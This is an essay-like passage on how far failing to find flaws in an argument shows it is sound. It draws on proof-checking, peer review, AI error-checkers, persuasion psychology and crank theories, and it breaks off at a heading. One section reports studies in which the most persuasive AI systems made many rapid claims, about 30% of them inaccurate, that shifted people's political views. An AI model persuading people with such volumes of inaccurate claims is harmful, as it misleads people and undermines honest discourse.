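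Percy Heawood's 1890 paper "Map-Colour Theorem" showed the flaw in Kempe's proof with a map of 25 regions on which Kempe's method fails. Kempe admitted the mistake but could not repair it. Heawood used part of Kempe's reasoning to prove that five colours are enough for any map. Four colours are enough for Heawood's map, but nobody proved that they are enough for every map until Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken did so with the help of a computer in 1976.

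Kempe's proof stood for eleven years without an objection, but it is hard to know how many people were checking it. The physicist Peter Guthrie Tait worked on the problem and published a different proof in 1880, which was also wrong and also lasted about eleven years. Many others probably took Kempe's result on trust. *How mathematicians obtain conviction*, by Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos, reports that mathematicians today often do the same. In a survey of 118 mathematicians, 72% agreed that it was not uncommon for them to believe a proof was correct because a journal had published it. Of 54 who had refereed papers, 39% said the same of proofs by an author they trusted, and 41% disagreed.

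### Language models as error-finders

*To Err Is Human* (2025) used an AI checker to look for mistakes in 60 randomly chosen published AI papers that had passed human review. The checker reported 316 possible mistakes. Human researchers examined all of them and confirmed 263, or 83%, so the papers' reviewers had let through more than four mistakes per paper on average. Most were small. The researchers rated 86 as more substantive, about 1.4 per paper, though even a substantive mistake doesn't necessarily undo a paper's conclusion.

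The same team planted 90 mistakes to measure how often the checker missed one. The checker found 60% of them. It did best on mathematics and formulas (67%) and worse on errors in the text (56%). If it misses natural mistakes at a similar rate, the 60 papers contained more than 400 mistakes.

Other tests produced much lower rates. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) describes a collection of 83 papers with 91 real errors, serious enough to have led to corrections or retractions. The best of ten models found 21% of them, and only 6% of the errors it reported matched a known one. The study treats the rest as false alarms because it assumes the papers were very unlikely to contain other errors. That assumption looks too generous to the papers, at least for minor mistakes, given how many the AI checker found in ordinary published papers.

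In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and Payan (2025) used language models to insert errors into peer-reviewed papers, with each error designed to invalidate one of the paper's main claims. The 713 test cases therefore address this question more directly than a count of slips does. The best model, GPT-5, located the error in 39% of cases when it could name ten suspect passages. Models have improved a great deal since these tests, so the rates probably understate what AI can find now.

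A high score can also come from an easy test. *sciwrite-lint* (2026), a tool that mainly checks references, caught 67 of the 68 broken citations and cross-references its developers had planted, with no false alarms. But when another AI system judged 379 of the tool's leading reports on real papers, it considered 14% correct, 60% false and the rest uncertain. Most of the false reports arose when the tool searched for a cited work by title and failed to find it.

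### What a clean review is worth

With measured values of d and f, we can calculate how much a clean review should raise confidence that an argument is sound. The table assumes that a flawed argument has a single hole and that the reader catches it at the measured rate. For the reviewers and the 2025 AI checker, it also assumes no false alarms, which for the AI checker means that people look at each report and discard the mistaken ones.

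| Reader and material | d | f | Likelihood ratio | From 50% | From 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-year students, short proofs | 0.48 | 0.39 | 1.2 | 54% | 6% |
| *BMJ* reviewer, trial report | 0.29 | 0 (assumed) | 1.4 | 58% | 7% |
| AI checker, published AI papers | 0.60 | 0 (assumed) | 2.5 | 71% | 12% |
| Selden and Selden's students after questioning | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 80% | 17% |

The students' false alarm rate in the first row comes from the one argument that Selden and Selden classed as a proof, which 7 of Inglis and Alcock's 18 undergraduates rejected. The last row covers only eight students and one valid proof, so the true false alarm rate could easily be 10% or 20% even though the observed rate was zero.

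Inglis and Alcock's mathematicians are not in the table because they missed no flaws, which would make the ratio infinite. Thirty-six judgements are too few to show that they never miss one. If they would really miss 5% of such flaws, their approval would have a ratio of about 12, even with a false alarm rate of 42%. That is enough to raise confidence from 50% to 92%. The same people might do much worse on a fifty-page paper outside their field.

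If two *BMJ* reviewers missed flaws independently, the ratio would be about 2, and confidence would rise from 50% to 66%. Shared blind spots probably make the real figures lower.

Publication may be weaker evidence than a single clean review. In Martyn's dialogue, the editor admits to Socrates that authors who keep sending a rejected paper to other journals will very probably get it published. Suppose that each journal uses one reviewer, who rejects a badly flawed paper 76% of the time, as the untrained *BMJ* reviewers did, and never rejects a sound one. Passing one such review has a likelihood ratio of about 4. But an author willing to try five journals will get the flawed paper published 75% of the time, which lowers the ratio to 1.3. Readers of a published paper usually don't know how many journals rejected it.

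## Why is it so convincing when every objection has already been answered?

Readers who look for a hole in an argument and find none rarely know how often they miss one, so they have to judge the argument by how the search went. Psychologists study this by asking people to argue against a persuasive message, then measuring their opinion of it and how certain they are of that opinion.

In 2004 Derek Rucker and Richard Petty showed people a persuasive advertisement and told some to argue against it and others just to think about it. The advertisement persuaded both groups equally, but those who had tried to argue against it were more certain of their new opinion. *Consumer Conviction and Commitment* (2014), a review of research on people's certainty about their opinions, explains that the evidence for a new opinion seems more impressive to people who looked for negatives before they changed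 their minds. Someone who only thought about the advertisement can still wonder what they would have found if they had looked.

This reasoning is sensible up to a point, because failing to find a flaw is usually some evidence that there isn't one. But researchers in this field often pick messages that people will find hard to fault. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) quotes a definition by Petty and John Cacioppo, who call a message strong if people who are told to think about it have mostly favorable thoughts. A false argument can be strong in this sense if readers don't notice what is wrong with it. If Rucker and Petty chose their advertisement this way, their participants were like readers of a text that its author had revised until similar readers had no objections left. The participants' failure to find a flaw was then almost no evidence that the advertisement was right.

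### People who resist also become more certain

Arguing against a message can also make people more certain of the opinion they started with. In 2002 Zakary Tormala and Petty had people argue against a message they disagreed with. Everyone read the same text, but the researchers told some people that its arguments were strong and others that they were weak. On average, people's opinions did not move towards the message, but those who thought they had resisted strong arguments were more certain of their original view.

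*Resistance strategies and attitude certainty in persuasion* (2023) describes two later experiments based on this one. The first involved 241 American students who favored drug tests for people on welfare. They read the same three arguments against testing, which the researchers introduced as either the strongest or the weakest available. The students then typed their thoughts for a computer analysis that was in fact fake. Half of them received a made-up score of 9 out of 10, with the message that they had refuted the arguments very well. In this half, certainty averaged 7.0 on a nine-point scale among students who had been told the arguments were the strongest and 6.1 among those told they were the weakest, a difference of about half a standard deviation.

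The other students received the same score for supporting their own opinion, and the label made no clear difference to them. A second experiment, with 287 participants and a different topic, showed the same pattern. The effect therefore seems real, though it depends on people believing they have refuted something.

The students' thoughts were about equally favorable to the message in all the groups. Their extra certainty came from what the researchers told them about the arguments and their own performance, and the scores were fake. People who win an argument in their own heads have only their own judgement that they won, which may be as unreliable as the fake scores.

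Suppose two friends read the same strong argument and both try to refute it. One fails and accepts the conclusion, while the other produces a bad refutation and rejects it. Both may end up more certain than if they had read it without trying to refute it. According to *Consumer Conviction and Commitment*, people who are certain of an opinion usually think less about new information, act on the opinion more and hold it longer. So failing to find a hole in an argument can make someone search less thoroughly the next time, even if the first search was poor.

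### When objections are hard to think of

People also notice how much effort an objection takes. *Consumer Conviction and Commitment* describes two hypothetical customers who turn down a salesperson. One easily thought of good replies and leaves feeling surer. The other almost gave in, couldn't think of a good counterargument, and leaves wondering whether the salesperson was right. The review cites a 2006 study by Tormala, Clarkson and Petty in which people who resisted a message but struggled to do so became less certain of their view.

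Psychologists call the wider phenomenon the ease-of-retrieval effect. People judge how common or plausible something is partly by how easily examples come to mind. In the best-known demonstration, published in 1991, Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked people to recall either six or twelve occasions when they had been assertive. Those asked for twelve rated themselves as less assertive than those asked for six, even though they had recalled more examples. They seem to have reasoned that an assertive person wouldn't have found it so hard to think of examples.

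The same reasoning can mislead someone looking for objections. A reader who wants two objections to a plan may think of them immediately and feel the plan is weak. If the same reader tries for ten and gets stuck after six, they may decide the plan is hard to fault, even though they found three times as many.

Being unable to think of an objection is stronger evidence that an argument is sound when the reader usually spots the flaws in such arguments. A historian of medieval trade who can't think of an objection to an argument in the field therefore has better evidence than a novice who can't, but the two may feel equally stuck.

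People can also become too confident when they don't think of alternatives. In a 1994 study described in the review, Koehler found that people were less confident when they had come up with several hypotheses about something, such as what a person does for a living, than when they had come up with only one. A reader who can't think of another explanation for the facts will tend to feel sure of the one on the page.

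### Messages that raise objections and answer them

An author can save readers the effort of finding objections and answering them by supplying both. Researchers call a message one-sided if it ignores opposing arguments and two-sided if it discusses them. A two-sided message may try to refute the opposing arguments or only mention them, and this choice affects how persuasive it is.

A 1999 meta-analysis by the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe, which he summarised in *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002), compared one-sided messages with messages that mentioned objections. Across 42 studies, messages that tried to refute the objections were more persuasive than one-sided ones, with an average correlation of 0.08. Across 65 studies, messages that mentioned objections without refuting them were less persuasive than one-sided ones, with a correlation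 of −0.05.

Both effects are small. If half of all readers were persuaded, a correlation of 0.08 would mean that the message with refutations persuaded about 54% of its readers and the one-sided message about 46%. In the other comparison, a message that mentioned objections without answering them would persuade about 48%, and the one-sided message about 52%.

The order of the three kinds of message has held up well on average. Allen, Hale and colleagues (1990) checked an earlier meta-analysis by Jackson and Allen in *Testing a model of message sidedness*. Across 17 messages, refuting objections worked best, ignoring them came second and mentioning them without a reply came last. Allen's 1991 meta-analysis also found that refuting objections helps and that merely raising them does not.

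Individual messages are much less predictable. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) pools all 107 comparisons of one-sided and two-sided messages, whether or not the two-sided messages refuted the objections. The average correlation was practically zero. The paper estimates that 95% of future comparisons would fall between −0.28 and 0.27, so discussing objections could easily help or hurt in any one case.

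Refuting objections may affect readers' certainty more than their opinions. Kellogg Insight's *What's in a Message Frame?* (2009) describes five experiments by Rucker, Petty and Pablo Briñol on products such as bicycles and pain relievers. They gave people the same information about a product, but one version's layout made it obvious that the writer had considered negatives as well as positives. People who saw that version didn't like the product more, but they were more certain of their opinion and, in one experiment, more willing to buy. The researchers think people worried less about missing negatives when the writer seemed to have looked for them.

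So readers partly rely on the author's search for holes instead of their own. This is reasonable if the author searched honestly and would have reported any holes they found. But the layout alone made people more certain, and an author can use the same layout without having searched.

### Why this works for false claims

A leaflet selling magnetic bracelets for arthritis might mention that some people suspect a placebo effect, in which patients feel better because they expect to. The seller's reply is that the bracelets also help dogs, which don't know what a bracelet is for. Many readers would find this decisive, especially if they had thought of the placebo objection themselves. But dogs can't report their own pain, so their owners report it, and the owners' expectations could affect those reports because they know which dogs are wearing bracelets.

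The leaflet's author only needed a reply whose flaw most readers would miss. The author also chose which objection to answer. A reader who sees an answer to the placebo objection may not ask whether anyone has compared the bracelets with identical ones that aren't magnetic.

O'Keefe concludes from the meta-analysis that good conduct and success don't conflict here, because advocates ought to defend their claims against objections and those who do are usually more persuasive. This is true of honest advocates. But the studies he combined compared messages that attempted a refutation with messages that didn't, and an attempted refutation can be wrong, so the results give someone with a false claim the same reason to answer objections.

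Ready replies to objections are weaker evidence that an argument is sound than they seem. Suppose a reader starts out 50% confident that an argument is sound, thinks of three objections, and finds a satisfying reply to each. If they treat the replies as independent, and each as 1.5 times as likely if the argument is sound as if it is flawed, their confidence rises to 77%. But the defenders of an old argument have probably met these objections before. If they have a satisfying reply to each objection 95% of the time when the argument is sound and 90% of the time when it is flawed, the three replies should raise the reader's confidence only to 54%.

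A good reply to a difficult objection is stronger evidence that an argument is sound. If defenders of a flawed argument could satisfy a specialist who raised such an objection only half the time, and defenders of a sound one could do so 95% of the time, a single satisfying reply would raise confidence in the argument from 50% to 66%. The specialist would have to judge the reply, because a newcomer might accept a bad one.

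### Nine arguments or three

Authors can also persuade people by giving more arguments. In a 1984 experiment, Petty and Cacioppo had students read either three or nine arguments for introducing a final examination that they would have to pass to graduate. The arguments were either strong or weak by the researchers' definition. The researchers told some students that the examination might start the following year, when it could affect them, and others that it would start in ten years.

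*論拠の質と数は区別しよう*, a Japanese account of the experiment, reports that the students with nothing at stake responded to the number of arguments but not to their quality. For those who might have to take the examination, extra strong arguments made the case more persuasive and extra weak ones made it less so.

Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, suggest that people who aren't reading carefully follow a rule that longer arguments are stronger. Readers may have learned this rule from experience, if the good arguments they met were usually longer and more detailed. The rule is useful only while it is easier to produce many good arguments than many bad ones.

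The students with something at stake seem to have read the way we would want. O'Keefe says in the summary of his meta-analysis that many studies have likewise found that readers respond more to the quality of arguments when they think harder about them. But a "high-quality" argument here is again one that provokes favorable thoughts. The experiments show that attentive readers reject arguments whose weaknesses people like them can see, but not that attention helps with a flaw that such readers can't see.

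The table compares the average effects of several choices that an author can make. The first two rows come from O'Keefe's meta-analysis and the others from O'Keefe and Hoeken.

| Change to the message | Studies | Average correlation with persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Raise objections and refute them, instead of ignoring them | 42 | 0.08 |
| Raise objections without refuting them, instead of ignoring them | 65 | −0.05 |
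| Spell the argument out instead of leaving parts implicit | 18 | 0.14 |
| Use strong arguments instead of weak ones | 13 | 0.19 |
| Give more evidence instead of less | 31 | 0.23 |

Adding evidence made at least as much difference as strengthening the arguments, although the two figures come from different experiments. O'Keefe and Hoeken examined 30 choices, and adding evidence was one of only two that they expected to help almost every time. Spelling an argument out gives critics more to attack, but it made messages more persuasive on average. Readers evidently don't find enough to attack in the added detail to outweigh the benefit.

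### AI systems that make dozens of claims

An AI system can produce nine arguments in seconds, much faster than a human author could assemble them. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and several universities have measured how this affects people's opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

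The researchers gave the models different instructions, such as telling stories or appealing to moral values. Telling the models to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the models were told simply to be as persuasive as possible. The team also counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Instructions that led to more claims usually persuaded more people, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra agreement.

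The most persuasive systems were also less accurate than average. Hackenburg's team estimated that systems combining the most persuasive models, training and instructions would make 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% would be inaccurate. The average system made 5.6, of which 16% were inaccurate. A listener would therefore hear six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation from the most persuasive systems and about one from the average system.

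The false claims alone don't seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. The inaccuracy may instead be a by-product of making so many claims. Either way, a reader has more holes to find and less time to look for each one.

A follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI systems with 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. Both tried to change strangers' minds in text conversations. The debaters moved people by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI systems wrote 294 words almost instantly.

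When the researchers limited AI systems to human speed and length, the systems made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. They lost their advantage over debaters who had since had extra coaching, and people rated their arguments as weaker. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed how much the systems could write and the effect shrank. But the limit also changed the pace of the conversation and made the systems seem more human, so the number of claims may not fully explain the change.

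A typical conversation in the study lasted 14 minutes, so 37 claims left the listener about 23 seconds for each, including reading it and typing a reply. Listeners didn't seem to notice which claims were false. Whether they felt that the persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the persuader's claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

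When a case rests on dozens of separate claims, refuting one leaves the others standing, so a long case can be hard to fault even though it gives a critic more chances to find a false claim. A listener who catches a false statistic can reasonably think that the remaining 36 claims still support the conclusion, even if several of those are false too. Long arguments cause a related problem in debates between AI systems, where an opponent is looking for the flaw.

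Hackenburg and colleagues do not know why more claims persuade more people. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one that matters to a particular listener, or people may take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. Only the last of these is the rule of thumb that Wood and colleagues described. Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that the long, rapid messages may have left people less chance to think of objections. But opinions that people form without much scrutiny tend not to last, so in that case the effects should have faded faster than those of human persuaders, and they did not.

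At a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The participants may have forgotten most of the claims rather than found the holes in them.

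## Do clever people find more holes, or only defend themselves better?

An able reader's failure to find holes in an argument should be better evidence that it is sound than a less able reader's, as it was when Inglis and Alcock's mathematicians judged short proofs. But few people care whether a proof about primes is correct. When readers want a conclusion to be true or false, they can also use their ability to defend arguments they like and attack those they don't.

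### More time on unwelcome arguments

Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, asked 54 American students to rate short arguments on both sides of seven issues. One argument was that the death penalty should be abolished because innocent people might be sentenced to death. Another was that the penalty should stay because an executed person can never commit another crime. The researchers told the students to judge only how well the conclusion followed from the premise, whether or not they agreed with the conclusion.

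On five of the seven issues, students with firm opinions rated the argument against their own side about half as strong as the argument for it. They also took significantly longer to read it. There was no clear difference on the other two issues, executing murderers under 16 and random alcohol checks on drivers. The students then wrote down whatever came to mind about some of the conclusions. Those who disagreed with a conclusion mostly wrote objections, and on two issues they wrote more than three times as many objections as supporting points.

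Edwards and Smith call this a disconfirmation bias, a tendency to search harder for faults in arguments that contradict one's beliefs. They think people search their memory for something to undermine an unwelcome argument but skip this step when the argument is welcome. The students spent an average of about 12 seconds on each argument, so those who agreed with an argument and found no hole in it may hardly have looked.

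Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, found the same pattern with arguments about affirmative action and gun control. People argued against the ones they disagreed with and uncritically accepted the ones they agreed with. The bias was stronger among those who knew more about politics, perhaps because they had more objections to draw on. If ability has the same effect as knowledge, a clever supporter's failure to find holes in an argument could be weaker evidence of soundness than an average supporter's.

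### Rejecting your own argument

People may miss holes in arguments they like because they can't see them or because they don't look. *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) used a trick to separate these explanations. In the study, 237 Americans solved five logic puzzles and wrote a short argument for each answer. They then saw each puzzle again with another person's answer and argument, and could change their own answer.

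For one puzzle, the researchers told participants that they had given a different answer from their real one, and presented their real answer and argument as someone else's. About half said afterwards that they had noticed. Of the rest, 56% rejected their own argument. They rejected 66% of the arguments for wrong answers and 41% of the arguments for right ones. In a second experiment, with 174 people, the last two figures were 69% and 43%.

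The second experiment also measured how critical people were while writing their arguments. Participants gave a quick answer, then wrote an argument for it and could change their answer. Among those who later missed the swap, 20% of people with a wrong answer and 24% of people with a right answer changed it at this stage.

We can calculate likelihood ratios from these results by counting a changed answer or a rejected argument as a reported hole, and arguments for right answers as sound. When people wrote an argument and stood by it, the ratio was 0.76 / 0.80, or about 1, so standing by it was no evidence that it was sound. When the same people accepted the argument thinking it was someone else's, the ratio was 0.57 / 0.31, or about 1.8. Many of them could see the flaw in their argument but had not looked for it.

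Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* points out that people who noticed the swap tended to be those who had done well on the puzzles. Those who missed it may not have been paying much attention, so the result, which is based on them, may not apply to the ablest reasoners. The swap also helped people who had answered wrongly, because the researchers attributed the right answer to them. Some may have rejected their old argument only because they now had a better answer to compare it with. Real opponents often have this advantage too, since they already have a rival conclusion in mind.

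Whether people find holes in an argument probably depends more on whether they disagree with its conclusion than on who wrote it. Trouche and colleagues cite earlier experiments with logic puzzles in which people accepted most arguments for conclusions they agreed with, valid or not. They were more critical of arguments for conclusions they disagreed with, and better at telling which were valid.

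### Does ability make the bias worse?

In 1991, David Perkins and colleagues reported that people with higher IQs gave more reasons for their own side of an issue but hardly any more for the other side. Keith Stanovich and Richard West later measured myside bias, the tendency to favour one's own side, in how people evaluate arguments and evidence, and found it about as large in people of high cognitive ability as in others. Both findings can be true, because someone can think of more reasons for their own side without judging the other side less fairly.

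The best-known evidence that ability makes bias worse is *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017), a study in which 1,111 American adults saw the results of an invented experiment. In one version, 223 patients who used a skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 who didn't use it got better and 21 got worse. Patients did better without the cream, since 84% of them improved, compared with 75% of those who used it. But many people conclude that the cream works because 223 is the largest number.

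Other participants saw the same numbers as evidence about whether banning concealed handguns reduces crime. The researchers swapped the column headings for some participants, so that the correct answer favored liberals in one version and conservatives in the other. People who were better with numbers were more likely to answer the skin cream question correctly, but on the gun question their ability helped only when the correct answer suited their politics. The liberals and conservatives who were best with numbers therefore disagreed the most.

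Kahan and colleagues had predicted this on the theory that numerate people do the extra calculation only when the obvious answer is unwelcome, and otherwise accept it like everyone else. If so, a clever supporter's failure to find a hole is no better evidence than anyone else's, because the supporter never used the ability needed to find it.

Later researchers have mostly failed to replicate the result. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, count one successful independent replication, six failures and three mixed outcomes. Members of the original team had suggested that the failures came from small, unrepresentative samples, so Stagnaro and colleagues tested 2,355 people from a nationally representative panel that one of the original researchers had agreed was suitable.

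The questions covered gun control and four other divisive topics. People were about 9 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their politics, but numerical ability helped equally whether or not it did. On gun control, politics made a difference of 19 points among the less numerate and 2 points among the more numerate. This is the opposite of the original pattern, though the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

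There is therefore good evidence for the bias, but not for the claim that numerical ability makes it worse. Ability doesn't remove the bias either, since politics made about the same difference at every level of numeracy, averaged across the five topics. These experiments don't test Taber and Lodge's result, which concerned political knowledge, so even if clever people aren't more biased, well-informed people may still be.

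Bias may depend more on how much work it takes to check the evidence. In *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) gave people invented figures on whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms in German towns affected support for extremism. Explaining how to do the calculation reduced the bias only slightly, but adding the percentages to the table reduced it substantially. Supporters may therefore be most likely to miss holes that take work to find, such as a misused statistic or a source that doesn't support the claim it's cited for.

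Suppose that supporters of average ability find 30% of the holes in an argument and opponents of average ability find 40%, while able supporters find 70% and able opponents 80%. Suppose also that all of them raise false alarms about 10% of sound arguments. Finding no holes is then more likely if the argument is sound than if it is flawed, by a factor of 1.3 for average supporters, 1.5 for average opponents, 3 for able supporters and 4.5 for able opponents. An able supporter's failure to find holes is therefore better evidence than an average opponent's. The 10-point gap between supporters and opponents matters more among able readers because they miss fewer holes.

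### When uneven scrutiny is reasonable

Edwards and Smith don't think their students were simply irrational. Looking for a fallacy takes effort, so it makes sense to look hardest where one is likely. If a conclusion conflicts with a well-supported belief, the argument for it probably has a hole. Scientists likewise check their procedure much more carefully when an experiment fails to show a well-established effect than when it succeeds. In 2008 the philosopher Thomas Kelly also argued that people can reasonably scrutinize evidence more closely when it goes against what they believe.

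This defence works only if people already had good reasons for the belief. Edwards and Smith doubt that people always have such reasons for their opinions on subjects such as abortion. They also noticed that students often repeated the same objection in different words, which does not strengthen a case.

Even people who divide their effort reasonably can misread the result. Someone might spend an hour on an argument against their view and find two holes, then spend a minute on an argument for it and find none. This doesn't show that the second argument is better. To compare the two fairly, they would have to allow for how much more likely they were to find a hole in an hour than in a minute.

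Prior beliefs can also affect ratings of an argument more than its quality does. Deans-Browne and Singmann (2025), in *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, asked people for their opinions on eight political claims, then had them rate a good or bad argument for each. People rated the good arguments higher, but agreeing with the claim affected their ratings more. Hedrih (2025), in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, reports that the effect of belief was about three times that of argument quality in the first experiment.

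In their third experiment, Deans-Browne and Singmann wrote left-leaning and right-leaning arguments from almost the same sentences, changing the order and the conclusion. People on each side preferred the version that ended with their own view. This is stronger evidence of bias than the threefold difference, which depends on how bad the bad arguments were. If those had been gibberish, quality would have had a larger effect.

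*Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments Cannot Explain Belief-Driven Argument Evaluation* (Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with 112 people and a six-point scale. People rated an argument 1.2 points higher when they completely agreed with its claim than when they completely disagreed, and they rated good arguments 0.68 points higher than inconsistent ones. The researchers found no sign that people were better at telling good arguments from bad when they disagreed with the conclusion. This conflicts with the experiments on logic puzzles, where disagreement seemed to make people more accurate as well as harsher. The political arguments may have been harder to judge because their flaws are less clear-cut than mistakes in logic.

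### Why an opponent's failed search counts for more

The psychologist Hugo Mercier and the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber think that uneven scrutiny reflects what reasoning is for. In their argumentative theory, set out in *Why do humans reason?* (2011), the function of reasoning is to persuade others with arguments and to evaluate the arguments others make. A speaker can start with a weak, one-sided argument because listeners will object if it isn't good enough. Listeners have to be more careful, since a bad argument could mislead them. *Scientists' Argumentative Reasoning* (Mercier and Heintz, 2013) extends the theory to scientists.

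Some of the evidence comes from group problem-solving. In a well-known puzzle, people see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must pick out the cards that could break the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Many choose E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but nothing behind the 4 could.

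In a 1998 experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil, 9% of people working alone solved a puzzle of this type, compared with 75% of groups of five or six. If groups had succeeded only when they included someone who could solve it alone, about 40% would have succeeded. Discussion therefore seems to have helped people find mistakes they would have missed alone. But the right answer to this puzzle is easy to recognise once someone explains it, which isn't true of most political or philosophical arguments.

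Godfrey-Smith and Yegnashankaran do not accept the evolutionary part of the theory. In *Reasoning as deliberative in function but dialogic in structure and origin*, they argue that reasoning has the form of a dialogue but serves individual deliberation. If they are right, people could still be better critics of others than of themselves.

Disliking the person who makes an argument may not be enough to make someone a good critic of it. Mercier and Sperber (2019) report an experiment in which people evaluated equally strong arguments from sources they either trusted or distrusted, and the source made no apparent difference. The source mattered a great deal in Hahn and colleagues' dialogues, where people had to take the evidence on trust. When readers can check an argument themselves, someone who disagrees with its conclusion is probably a more useful critic than someone who dislikes the person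 making it.

An opponent's failure to find a hole can be stronger evidence than a supporter's, even if opponents are just harsher and no better at telling good arguments from bad. Suppose supporters find no hole in 84% of sound arguments and 69% of flawed ones, so sound arguments pass 1.2 times as often as flawed ones. If opponents mark every argument down by the same amount, they might pass only 50% of the sound ones and 31% of the flawed ones, and sound arguments then pass 1.6 times as often. An argument has to seem unusually good to satisfy a harsh reader, so the arguments that do are more likely to be sound. This advantage disappears if the opponent knows too little to find the hole or doesn't bother to read the argument.

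Opponents who search hard and find nothing may change their minds, and outsiders will then count them as supporters. So it matters what people believed when they searched. A convert who first tried to refute an argument is better evidence for it than a lifelong supporter. Opponents who find no hole but keep their view have little reason to announce it, so outsiders will hear more often from those who think they found one.

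## Can a layperson tell a crank theory from a correct one by its arguments?

Someone who rejects an argument's conclusion is often a good critic of the argument, but only if they know enough to find the hole. Few people know enough ancient history to argue with an author who has spent decades on it. A layperson who finds no hole in such an author's argument needs to know how often they would also find none in a crank's.

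### Velikovsky and his critics

Immanuel Velikovsky, a psychiatrist, argued in *Worlds in Collision* (1950) that Venus came out of Jupiter as a comet, passed close to the Earth around 1500 BC and caused the disasters described in the Book of Exodus. He drew his evidence from myths and ancient texts from around the world. In *Ages in Chaos* (1952) he argued that historians had misaligned Egyptian and Israelite history by about five centuries, and that correcting this would make the two sets of records match.

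Velikovsky's *Worlds in Collision* became a bestseller. Astronomers protested so strongly that Macmillan, which published the book and also sold textbooks to universities, handed it to another company. The dispute went on for decades. Velikovsky had predicted that Venus would be hot, and it was. His critics replied that its thick atmosphere traps the sun's heat, and that a comet on the path he described couldn't have settled so quickly into Venus's nearly circular orbit.

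The astronomer Carl Sagan, one of those critics, recalled discussing the book with a professor of Semitic studies. The professor thought the ancient history was nonsense but the astronomy was impressive. Sagan thought roughly the opposite. Each man saw the holes in the part he knew about, and a reader who knew neither subject might have seen none.

Scott Alexander, who wrote *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, read Velikovsky and his critics as a layperson and found each side convincing in turn. Reading other cranks, some of them almost as clever as Velikovsky, finally helped him. Their books traced Noah's Flood to the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation or giant waves from a meteor strike. Every theory seemed practically proven, but they couldn't all be true.

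Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to accept what professors of archaeology think. If someone offers him a good argument that the early Bronze Age was completely different from what they describe, he will agree that it makes sense but refuse to change his mind. He named this habit after learned helplessness, psychologists' term for giving up on escape after repeated failures. He finds fringe medicine just as hard to judge, especially theories that blame everything on some obscure chemical in the body.

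Alexander could use the rival theories to estimate roughly how often he spots a flawed argument, which most readers never get to do. If someone reads five mutually exclusive theories and finds no hole in the case for any of them, they have missed the flaws in at least four, because at most one theory is true. The test is slightly harsh, since the crank books that reach most readers are those that convinced earlier readers. But people can try it in any field with enough cranks, without first learning the field.

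### How failed theories absorb objections

In *Immunizing Strategies and Epistemic Defense Mechanisms*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Johan Braeckman describe two ways a belief can survive almost any criticism. An immunizing strategy is an argument that believers bring in from outside to protect the belief. A defence mechanism has the same effect but is part of the belief itself.

Velikovsky's case includes an example of each. A supporter might say that astronomers rejected him to protect their careers, which is an immunizing strategy because nothing in his history of Venus implies it. Velikovsky also held that humanity had repressed its memory of the catastrophes. This is a defence mechanism, because it is part of his theory and explains why ancient writers didn't describe the events more plainly. A believer can also use it to explain why the book made people angry.

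Boudry and Braeckman also describe pseudoscientists who switch between versions of a theory and accuse critics of misrepresenting it. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named this tactic after the motte and bailey, a medieval castle with a strong tower and land that was pleasant to occupy but hard to defend. An astrologer might claim that the planets shape people's characters, then respond to an objection by saying that astrology is only a way of thinking about oneself. The objection doesn't apply to this weaker claim, and a reader who misses the switch will think that the stronger one has survived. Writing down the original claim before reading any replies makes the switch easier to notice.

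A theory isn't false just because its defenders have explained away a failure. In the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Some kept the theory and proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. Urbain Le Verrier calculated where the planet should be, and observers in Berlin found Neptune close to that spot in 1846. He later proposed another unseen planet to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers named it Vulcan and searched for it but never found it, and Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained the oddity without it.

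A reader in 1845 or 1860 could hardly have told from the arguments that Neptune was real and Vulcan was not. But both proposals included a predicted position, so astronomers could test them by looking there. The claim that astronomers are protecting their careers includes no comparable prediction to check.

### Two lists of answers

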